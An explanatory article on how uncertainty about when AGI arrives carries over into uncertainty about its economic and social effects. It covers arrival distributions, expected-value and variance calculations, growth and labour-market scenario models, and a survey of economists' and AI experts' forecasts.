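# How uncertainty about when AGI arrives becomes uncertainty about its effects on society

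## The arrival of AGI, its deployment and its effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Credible forecasts of its arrival range from next year into the next century. Most forecasts of AI's effects on economic growth, employment, the balance of power or human safety depend on an assumed arrival date, whether stated or not, so uncertainty about the date makes the effects uncertain too. How much of the uncertainty carries over depends partly on factors that have little to do with the date, such as how quickly firms and governments adopt AGI once it exists.

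### Capability, deployment, transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the American policy institute RAND, separates three events that are often lumped together as "the arrival of AGI". The first is capability, when a system able to do the work exists, most likely inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when organisations build the system into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the system has significant effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

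Computer scientists mostly forecast AI's capabilities, while economists mostly forecast the transformation it will bring. Suppose a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right, because they are predicting different events and deployment could take the fifteen years in between. If both are right, a minister who expects jobs to disappear in 2030 would be preparing for the labour market shock fifteen years too early. It would be more dangerous to assume that AGI itself will not arrive until 2045, since a system that can help build weapons or break into networks may do harm long before it is widely deployed.

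The length of time between AGI's arrival and its effects on society is also uncertain. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But signing up for a chatbot is a much shallower change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, so ChatGPT's rapid uptake does not rule out a similar delay for AGI. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate, able to do any entry-level job but lacking the experience and trust that senior jobs require. Ord guessed that gaining them could take between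 six months and twenty years, depending on the job. If so, someone who knew exactly when AGI would arrive could still be wrong by two decades about when it would affect a given profession.

The three stages follow a single capability from its arrival to its effects, so different capabilities can be at different stages at the same time. Companies deploy weaker systems before AGI arrives, and those systems have effects of their own. Unemployment could therefore reach double digits before AGI exists.

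### Reading an arrival distribution

A forecaster can express uncertainty about when AGI will arrive by assigning a probability to each possible year, and perhaps to "never", so that the probabilities add up to 100%. These probabilities form an arrival distribution. Its mode is the most probable year. Its percentiles are the dates by which the probability of arrival reaches a given level, so AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the 10th percentile and a 90% chance of arriving by the 90th. The 50th percentile, or median, is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and a forecaster who states one expects the actual outcome to fall outside it one time in five.

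Distributions for AGI's arrival are usually right-skewed, with an early peak and a tail that stretches over decades, because AGI that does not yet exist cannot arrive before today but could be delayed indefinitely. In an invented example with ten equally likely cases, AGI arrives in 2028, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2042, 2055 and 2090. The mode is 2028, but AGI arrives later in seven of the ten cases. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth cases, is 2032. The mean is 2040 because the one very late case raises it. If that case moved from 2090 to 2190, the mean would rise to 2050, but the mode and median would not change. The median is therefore safer to quote, and a forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean.

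Real forecasts have the same shape. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay written for the research organisation Forethought in the spring of 2026, describes two of them. One is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting AGI soon, and predicts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

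Ord's own distribution was broader. Its median was 2038, and its 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years, or roughly from 2029 to 2126. The interval starts nine years before the median and ends about 88 years after it. Ord was also forecasting a different event, "transformative AI", defined as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were bad and is already doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Doubling the pace of progress is an effect on the world, which comes at a later stage than the ability Kokotajlo's test measures. Some of the eight years between the two medians may therefore come from the different definitions, and the rest from a real disagreement about AI.

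No single year reports Kokotajlo's forecast fairly. On Kokotajlo's own figures, AI of this kind would probably not have arrived by 2028. The median, 2030, is accurate, but Ord expects almost everybody to hear "in four years" as "in three to five", and so to miss both the 10% chance of arrival within a year and the 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. Dividing the same distribution by American presidential terms shows more clearly what a single date leaves out. Kokotajlo's figures implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Somebody who planned only for the most likely term would have prepared for the wrong one about two times in three.

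Naming a year for AGI's arrival also does damage when that year passes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI far beyond human ability appears within a few years, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. By then, the date had reached many more people than the note was likely to reach.

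Some disagreements about dates disappear when people consider the whole probability distribution. Suppose one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's distribution, which puts more probability on ten to twenty years but leaves a chance of an earlier transformation that would matter enormously.

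Ord goes further and argues that everyone should hold a broad distribution over when AGI will arrive, because well-informed people disagree widely and many of them are unsure themselves. The second reason is stronger. Experts disagree partly because they are forecasting different events under the same name, and pooling their forecasts adds spread that doesn't reflect uncertainty about any one event.

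A broad distribution of arrival dates can also shift over time. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates of Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, only slightly earlier. Three months later, progress at the AI company Anthropic was estimated to be running at about twice its historical rate, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks at 35% to 65% before 2028. Kokotajlo, a co-author, had given 27% by 2028 in the spring. Ord's median was still 2038 when Wiblin asked about it in July.

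### A threshold without a sharp edge

All these dates presuppose that observers could recognise AGI when it arrives. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. From the valley, hikers can see that they will enter the cloud and later climb above it, and they can pack for both. On the slope, the haze thickens gradually, and they cannot agree on the step at which they entered. The concept of AGI is similarly useful for planning from a distance but becomes much less useful when AGI is close.

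By September 2026, AI was advanced enough that people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same as a personal view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Benchmark results were also open to interpretation. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Its rating therefore depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model alone or the model with its surrounding software. Researchers interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI”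 is imminent* disagreed by years about when AGI arrives. One held that it came with the first large language models, while others thought that current systems still lack a creative spark or learn far too inefficiently.

Measurements of capability from late 2026 do not fully support either side. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, found that public models are improving rapidly at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that those abilities are getting harder to measure. METR's original chart had shown that the length of task leading models can complete, measured by the time a person needs, was doubling every four months. The update added far longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon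 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that calls for judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the estimated task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate.

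The date of AGI's arrival is uncertain because it depends on both how fast AI improves and which level of ability counts as AGI. Evidence about AI's abilities reduces the first uncertainty but not the second, so the definition accounts for a larger share of the total as AI approaches the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that uncertainty about progress has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 years, and uncertainty about the definition has one of 3 years. If the two are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add. The total standard deviation is then the square root of 400 + 9, or 20.2 years, and the definition accounts for about 2% of the variance. Now suppose AI has come so close to the threshold that uncertainty about progress has shrunk to 2 years. The total is then the square root of 4 + 9, or 3.6 years, and the definition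 accounts for 69% of the variance.

Only a stated test can narrow the uncertainty about what counts as AGI. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the phrase precisely before it could give the prediction a probability, of around 6%. A precise test makes a forecast clearer, but it also moves the forecast away from the event people care about. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus must write criteria that a judge can check, and Sarma and colleagues argue that the resulting narrower targets are easier to hit, so the forecast dates are probably earlier than they would be for AGI in the broad sense.

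Even one forecaster using one body of evidence gives different dates for different AGI thresholds. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 for an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers, and 2030 for AI at the level of top experts in virtually everything. Ord sets the threshold where the consequences become civilisational, because that is the deadline for most plans. This is sensible, but the threshold is still imprecise, because his examples of such consequences include half of all people becoming permanently unemployable and a doubling of the rate of technological progress, which could easily happen years apart.

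### A fixed year, or the moment of arrival

Under terms from October 2025, OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that AGI existed. In April 2026 the companies replaced this condition with a fixed date, and the payments now run until 2030 whether or not AGI has arrived. This account comes from *多位行业领袖宣布AGI到来，AI能力测量单位从模型转向系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

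Some questions about AI's effects concern a fixed year, so uncertainty about when AGI arrives directly affects the answers. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked experts and practised forecasters how likely AI is to have reached various levels of impact by 2040, on a scale the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. To answer, a panellist has to consider both the chance that AGI arrives before 2040 and how much society will have done with it by then. If AGI arrives in 2028, society has twelve years to deploy it. If it arrives in 2038, society has two, and if it arrives in 2045, the answer depends wholly on weaker systems.

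Other questions concern the time after AGI arrives, whenever that is. Sarma and colleagues identify two that divide experts: how quickly AGI would transform the economy, and how quickly human-level AI would improve to far beyond that level. A person can hold a firm opinion on either while having no idea whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Two people can also agree about everything that follows arrival and still give very different forecasts for 2040, because one expects AGI in 2030 and the other in 2050.

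The arrival date still matters for forecasts about the years after AGI arrives, because it determines what sort of world AGI arrives in. Ord contrasts arrival in 2028, probably under the same American president and with the same leading companies and much the same technology, with arrival in 2035. By 2035, an investment bubble may have burst and brought down today's leading companies, China may have built a chip industry to rival the West's, and years of rising unemployment may have turned the public against AI or made strict regulation popular. A forecast of unemployment for the five years after arrival could differ considerably between those two worlds, even if the AI were identical.

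## Turning a range of dates into a range of outcomes

A forecast for a fixed year such as 2040 has to allow for every possible arrival date, including dates after 2040. The forecaster estimates how likely the outcome would be if AGI arrived in each possible year, multiplies each estimate by the probability of arrival in that year, and adds up the results. This rule is the law of total probability. For an outcome O and an arrival date T, it reads:

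P(O) = Σ P(O | T = t) × P(T = t)

The vertical bar means "given that", and Σ means the sum of the terms for all possible dates t, including "never".

In an invented example, AGI arrives in 2028 with probability 0.3, in 2034 with probability 0.4, or in 2045 with probability 0.3. A forecaster puts the chance of unemployment above 10% in 2040 at 40% if AGI arrives in 2028, 20% if it arrives in 2034 and 5% if it arrives in 2045. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%, or 21.5%.

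Published dates are about as far apart as these invented ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expected arrival dates for transformative AI, a somewhat higher bar than AGI because it requires wide economic use. The earliest is 2027, from two forecasts by people who expect it very soon. The Metaculus median in April 2026 is 2032, and the latest date, from a survey of AI researchers, is 2047. The formula needs one forecaster's probability for every date, but each of these dates is a different source's central estimate, so they can't be used in it directly.

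The same weighting gives the average of a quantity such as economic output. Suppose that after AGI arrives, it raises output by 5% a year, continuously compounded, relative to what output would have been without AGI. After n years, output is e^(0.05n) times its level without AGI, where e is about 2.718.

| Arrival | Probability | Years of extra growth by 2040 | Output in 2040 (no-AGI path = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
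| 2028 | 0.3 | 12 | 1.82 |
| 2034 | 0.4 | 6 | 1.35 |
| 2045 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 |

The range of dates gives a 30% chance that output is 82% higher, a 40% chance that it is 35% higher, and a 30% chance that it is unchanged. Mean output is 0.3 × 1.82 + 0.4 × 1.35 + 0.3 × 1.00, or about 1.39 times the no-change level. The last row assumes that AI weaker than AGI adds nothing to output, which keeps the example simple but is probably false.

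### Why the average date gives the wrong average

Using only the average arrival date for AGI, instead of the full table, underestimates the expected gain in output by more than a third. The average date is mid-2035, which leaves four and a half years of extra growth by 2040 and gives output of 1.25, whereas the true mean is 1.39.

Most of the error comes from the 2045 case. Arrival in 2045 makes the mean date later, but it cannot push output in 2040 below the no-AGI path, because the extra growth has not started by then. The average number of years of extra growth by 2040 is 6, not 4.5, and six years of it gives 1.35, which closes nearly three quarters of the gap. The rest comes from compounding, since the extra growth in the 2028 case compounds for twelve years and outweighs what the later cases lose.

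Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, is the general rule. A curve is convex if a straight line drawn between any two points on it never passes below it. If the outcome is a convex function of the date, the mean outcome is at least as large as the outcome on the mean date:

mean of f(T) ≥ f(mean of T)

The curve of 2040 output against arrival date is convex. It falls steeply for early dates, less steeply for later ones, and is flat after 2040. For a concave curve, which bends the other way, the inequality reverses, and the outcome at the mean date overstates the mean outcome. The two are equal for every spread of dates only if each year of delay changes the outcome by the same amount.

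Using the mean date as a shortcut becomes less accurate as growth gets faster. If AGI added 15% a year instead of 5%, mean output in 2040 would be 3.10 times the no-AGI path, but the mean date would give 1.96. The 2028 case would account for 59% of the true mean, despite having a probability of only 0.3. A long tail of late dates also makes the shortcut worse. With growth at 5% again, moving the last date from 2045 to 2145 pushes the mean date to mid-2065, so the shortcut gives no extra output in 2040, while the true mean is still 1.39. If AGI might never arrive, there is no mean date to use, but the mean outcome is as easy to calculate as before.

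The median date, 2034, does better because it gives the correct median output, 1.35. The median carries over because a later arrival never raises output in 2040, so ranking the cases by date also ranks them by output, in reverse. Other percentiles carry over in the same way if only the date is uncertain. But a treasury estimating expected tax revenue needs the mean, which the median date also understates.

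### Thresholds, ceilings and distant horizons

Some outcomes depend on whether one event comes before another. Suppose a law on AI safety takes effect at the start of 2033. In the three-date example, the law comes before AGI if AGI arrives in 2034 or 2045, which has a 70% chance. If the middle date moves from 2034 to 2032, that chance drops to 30%, even though the mean date shifts by less than ten months and mean output in 2040 rises only from 1.39 to 1.44. The mean date falls after 2033 in both cases, so a forecaster who relied on it alone would be certain both times that the law would come first.

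Using only three dates exaggerates the swing. With a smooth distribution, delaying a law lowers its chance of preceding AGI by exactly the probability that AGI arrives during the delay, which can still be large. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI matching top experts arrives during the current American presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. On those figures, a law that takes effect when the next term begins has a 72% chance of preceding such AI. If the law is delayed by one term, the chance falls to 37%.

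Other outcomes have a ceiling. Suppose, again with invented figures, that firms adopt AGI gradually, and the share using it n years after arrival is 1 − e^(−0.2n). In 2040 the share is 91% if AGI arrived in 2028, 70% if it arrived in 2034, and zero if it won't arrive until 2045. By 2060 the three shares are 99.8%, 99.4% and 95%, so the arrival date makes little difference. By 2100 all three exceed 99.99%, and a forecaster with no idea which date is right could still predict the share almost exactly.

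Forecasting further ahead removes the effect of AGI's arrival date only if the outcome has a ceiling of this kind, and output in the first example has none. An economy that got AGI in 2028 is 2.34 times as large as one that got it in 2045, and the ratio is the same in 2060 and every year after, because both are then growing at the same rate. The growth rate in 2060 is therefore identical for all three arrival dates. Whether the date matters in the long run can depend on whether the forecast is of a level or a growth rate.

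### Economic models that take the date as an input

The model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) has both a threshold and a ceiling. Machines automate the economy's tasks one after another, finishing after either 5 or 20 years. Both figures come from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) quotes him as expecting AGI in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence".

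Wages in the model rise at first as automation advances, because machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Once so few tasks are left for people alone that labour is no longer scarcer than capital, wages collapse to what a machine would earn for the same work. In the 5-year scenario this happens after about three years. In the 20-year scenario wages grow slightly before they collapse, also before full automation. Both scenarios end with wages at the machine level and the economy growing by 18% a year. A wage forecast for the year of the collapse therefore depends almost entirely on when AGI arrives, but a forecast for the end of the century hardly depends on it.

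The effects may also start more slowly if AGI comes early. Korinek expects robots that can do any human job to take more than five years, so automation of physical work would lag behind if AGI arrived soon. The formula can include this delay because each date has its own conditional forecast. If extra growth in the three-date example began three years after a 2028 arrival, output in that case would be 1.57 instead of 1.82, and the mean would fall from 1.39 to 1.31.

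*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) puts a probability distribution over arrival dates into a growth model. The model has a separate path for each year in which transformative AI might arrive, up to sixty years ahead, and one in which it never does. Households do not know which path they are on. When the AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and households that are richer at that moment receive a larger share of the income from it. Households therefore save heavily in advance and demand high interest on loans, since they could use the money to buy capital instead.

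Maresca ran the model with two distributions, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus, which gave more probability to the next few years. When households competed for shares, which were proportional to wealth, the one-year interest rate started at 9.9% on Cotra's dates and 16.3% on those from Metaculus. Without that competition, it was about 3% on both. So switching to the earlier dates raised the rate by more than six percentage points under one assumption about who benefits from AI, and hardly changed it under the other. With competition, the rate on thirty-year loans was similar for the two distributions, at 12.2% and 12.5%, probably because thirty years covers most of the likely dates in both.

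Households in the model save around 80% of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme, and productivity growth jumps to 30% a year when AGI arrives, so these numbers should not be read as predictions of real interest rates. The mechanism still matters for anyone who uses the law of total probability and so treats the outcome as something that happens once the date is settled. Interest rates respond to the *distribution* of dates, so uncertainty about AGI can change the economy years before AGI exists.

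### From the pace of AI to the economy of 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents the most detailed recent model of the next few years. It calculates how the American economy would change by 2030 depending on how quickly AI improves and spreads, without using an arrival date for AGI.

Three inputs describe the pace of AI. The first is its reach, the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, weighted by the pay they account for. The second is adoption, the fraction of the work within reach that people do with AI. The third is the productivity gain each time they use it. Two further inputs describe what happens to workers: how much of AI's work automates tasks rather than helping people do them, and how many new human tasks appear for each one automated. The scenarios also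 vary how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how fast employers advertise jobs in growing occupations.

The model first multiplies reach by adoption. In the "substantial" scenario, AI reaches 30% of tasks by 2030 and people use it for 40% of that work, so it is involved in 12% of all work. The model then multiplies that 12% by the gain per use (0.45 in logarithms) and by labour's 60% share of income, which gives a productivity increase of about 3%.

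GDP rises much more, by 8.3%, because automation makes capital more useful and firms build more of it. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would without AI. The division of the gain between workers and owners of capital depends on how easily the economy can supply this capital. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, the average wage would rise 5.6%. In the main version, capital is scarcer, so its owners take more of the gain and the average wage rises 2.1%.

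The last step is the labour market. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. As demand for these workers falls, some have to look for other kinds of work, and switching takes time, as it would for a software engineer who wants to become an electrician. Their wages fall too slowly to keep them all employed, so the drop in demand causes both lower pay and unemployment. AI also speeds up research, but this adds very little by 2030 in any scenario.

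| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach, 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP in 2030, above the no-AI path** | **1.6%** | **8.3%** | **32.4%** |
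| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, against the no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, against the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The effect on GDP is about 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although none of the three inputs for AI's pace is more than about three times as large when measured as the model uses them. This is because the model multiplies the inputs (2.5 × 3 × 2.7 ≈ 20). Averaging them is therefore as misleading as averaging the dates. Halfway between the modest and extreme values, reach is 35%, adoption is 40% and the logarithmic gain is 0.55. Their product is 0.077, while the average of the two scenarios' products is 0.126.

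A survey that accompanied the model shows how the order of calculation can affect the result. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and converted the answers into the model's inputs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, reports that the typical respondent's answers imply GDP 10% higher in 2030. When the researchers ran the model separately for each person who had answered every question, the median result was 8.6%, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. Some of the difference may come from the sample, because only 3,259 people answered every question. The second method is better for a forecaster because it also shows the spread of results.

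Almost all of the divergence between the three scenarios comes after 2027, so a forecast that stopped there would make the pace of AI look almost irrelevant. The scenarios start from the same readings in mid-2026, with 14% of tasks within AI's reach and people using it for 10% of that work. Economic data from late 2026 therefore cannot rule out any of them. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising, though an unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs.

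A forecaster combining this model with an arrival distribution would have to decide which pace of AI goes with each date. Korinek and colleagues do not do this or assign probabilities to the scenarios. If someone matched the extreme, substantial and modest scenarios to the three invented dates and gave them weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean gain in GDP by 2030 would be 13.5%, well above the 8.3% in the substantial scenario. But the matching would be guesswork, because AGI could arrive in 2028 and spread slowly, or systems short of AGI could spread fast enough to produce the substantial scenario.

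In the extreme scenario, AI advances faster and a given amount of it also harms workers more, so the table cannot show how much of the unemployment is due to speed alone. One variant in the paper keeps AI's reach, adoption and productivity gain from the substantial scenario, but makes automation as disruptive as in the extreme scenario and capital harder to supply. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but total labour income, which rose slightly in the original substantial scenario, falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

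Even with the path of AI held fixed, some results are very uncertain. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is anywhere from 9% below the no-AI path to 30% above it, depending on how readily the economy supplies capital. Whether cognitive workers face mass unemployment or a collapse in pay depends on how quickly their wages adjust. If wages adjust at once, they fall by 42% and unemployment among these workers is 2.6%, but if wages hardly adjust, unemployment is 24%.

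The model also omits catastrophes, business cycles, financial crises and political responses, as well as the possibility that falling incomes reduce demand and so destroy more jobs. It stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, so Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate of the effect on research as a likely lower bound. Economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about the scenarios. According to Anthropic, some thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what the data already show, and some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

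Knowing when AGI will arrive would not settle that last doubt, which is about what AI does to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) suggests, based on economists' forecasts, that experts disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and less about how soon it will come.

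## How much of the uncertainty comes from AI progress

If someone learned exactly when AGI will arrive, forecasts of its effects would become more certain, but not completely certain. The law of total variance measures how much of the uncertainty would go. For an outcome O and an arrival date T, it reads:

Var(O) = E[Var(O | T)] + Var(E[O | T])

Var is the variance and E is the mean. The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, after a forecaster learned the date. The second is the variance of the mean outcome across dates, which learning the date would remove.

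In the three-date example, AGI added 5% a year to output no matter when it arrived, so the date alone determined output in 2040. Suppose instead that AGI adds either 2% or 15% a year, with equal probability and independently of the date, so that its effect is uncertain too. These figures are also invented.

| Arrival | Probability | Output in 2040 at 2% | Output in 2040 at 15% | Mean | Variance |
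|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.3 | 1.27 | 6.05 | 3.66 | 5.71 |
| 2034 | 0.4 | 1.13 | 2.46 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 2045 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average variance within dates is 0.3 × 5.71 + 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0, or about 1.89. The means for the three dates have a variance of 1.13 around the overall mean of 2.12. The total variance is therefore about 3.02. Differences between the dates account for 37% of it, and the remaining 63% is variation within each date.

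A forecaster who learned the size of the yearly gain but not the date would remove only 32% of the variance, about half of that 63%. The other 31% comes from how the gain and the date combine, so removing it requires knowing both. AGI makes a large difference by 2040 only if it arrives early and the yearly gain is large, such as 15%. The split also depends on the range of possible gains. If AGI added either 4% or 6% a year, learning the date alone would remove 86% of the variance.

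### A survey that asked both questions

To find the split for real forecasts, researchers need to know what people expect of AI and, separately, how they think AI would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues asked the same people both questions between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

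Respondents considered three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI assists people and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

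The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The rapid scenario goes somewhat beyond AGI because it includes physical work. The survey therefore shows roughly how much it would help a forecaster to know whether AGI will arrive by 2030, but not how much more it would help to know the exact date.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They disagreed considerably, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 17% to 60% for slow progress and from 7% to 20% for rapid progress.

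Their economic forecasts varied much less between scenarios. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2029 if progress was slow, 2.6% if it was moderate and 3.3% if it was rapid. Taking all scenarios into account, the median forecast was 2.5%. The typical 80% interval ran from 1.0% to 4.0% overall and from 1.2% to 5.5% in the rapid scenario, so growth of 3% would fall well within both ranges.

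In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for 2045 to 2049 was 3.5% a year among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts. Economists expected larger changes in the labour market. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58.3% overall and 55.0% in the rapid scenario, for which Karger and colleagues give an 80% interval of 45.5% to 61%.

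Most of the economists expected AI to advance a long way but GDP growth to change little. In their written explanations, many predicted that AI would raise productivity only after a long delay, as electricity did. Others expected ageing populations, trade wars and falling immigration to offset part of the gain, or thought the time needed to build power plants and data centres would hold AI back.

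### Four sources of variance

Respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid scenario and for their overall view. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's percentiles, using a normal curve for GDP growth, and calculated what that person must believe about slow and moderate progress combined. For example, suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expects 3.3% growth in it and 2.5% overall. They must then expect about 2.4% if progress is slow or moderate, because 0.14 × 3.3 + 0.86 × 2.37 = 2.5.

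The researchers then pooled the distributions and applied the law of total variance, conditioning on the scenario instead of the date. They split each of the law's two terms into forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters, which gave four parts. The table shows each part as a share of total variance.

| Forecast | Own uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
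|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth to 2030, economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth to 2050, economists | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10% in 2030, economists | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

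Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounts for 94.9% of the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for the other 5.1%. For participation in 2050, the share from disagreement within scenarios is smaller among economists, at 40%, and is 62% among AI experts.

Learning how fast AI will progress could even make an economist less certain about GDP growth to 2030. The standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points overall, 1.36 if progress is slow or moderate, and 1.98 if progress is rapid. This is consistent with the law of total variance, because the variance has to fall only on average, not in every scenario. One respondent explained that rapid progress could bring much higher productivity, but also expensive retooling and AI systems that fail in complicated settings.

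Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI, but their figures support a somewhat weaker claim. Recessions, wars and immigration also make growth uncertain within each scenario, and would do so even if AI stopped improving. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16.1% of the uncertainty, but only 5.6 percentage points of that arise in the rapid scenario. The rest arises in the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may be disagreeing about ageing or trade as much as about AI. For participation in 2050, the rapid scenario accounts for just 7.4 of the 39.7 points. Still, 5.6 points is far more than the 0.3 that comes from disagreement about AI progress.

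### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had come to the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve, and less because they disagree about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well its services will replace human ones.

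Published forecasts give this view some support. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that current AI can affect 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The highest comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI can automate most tasks within two decades. Two forecasters with identical views on economics would reach very different answers if they started from such different assumptions about AI.

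The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times his original result. The formula's inputs describe both what AI can do and what firms will pay for, so a disagreement about them can involve both. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes a similar spread of forecasts to three assumptions and argues that we can already test each one against evidence.

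Cunningham also studied different people than Karger's group did. A few of the published forecasts predict explosive growth, and those few account for most of the spread. Most people in the survey don't expect explosive growth. Both conclusions could therefore be correct, if views about AI separate the most extreme forecasters from everyone else and views about economics separate the rest from each other.

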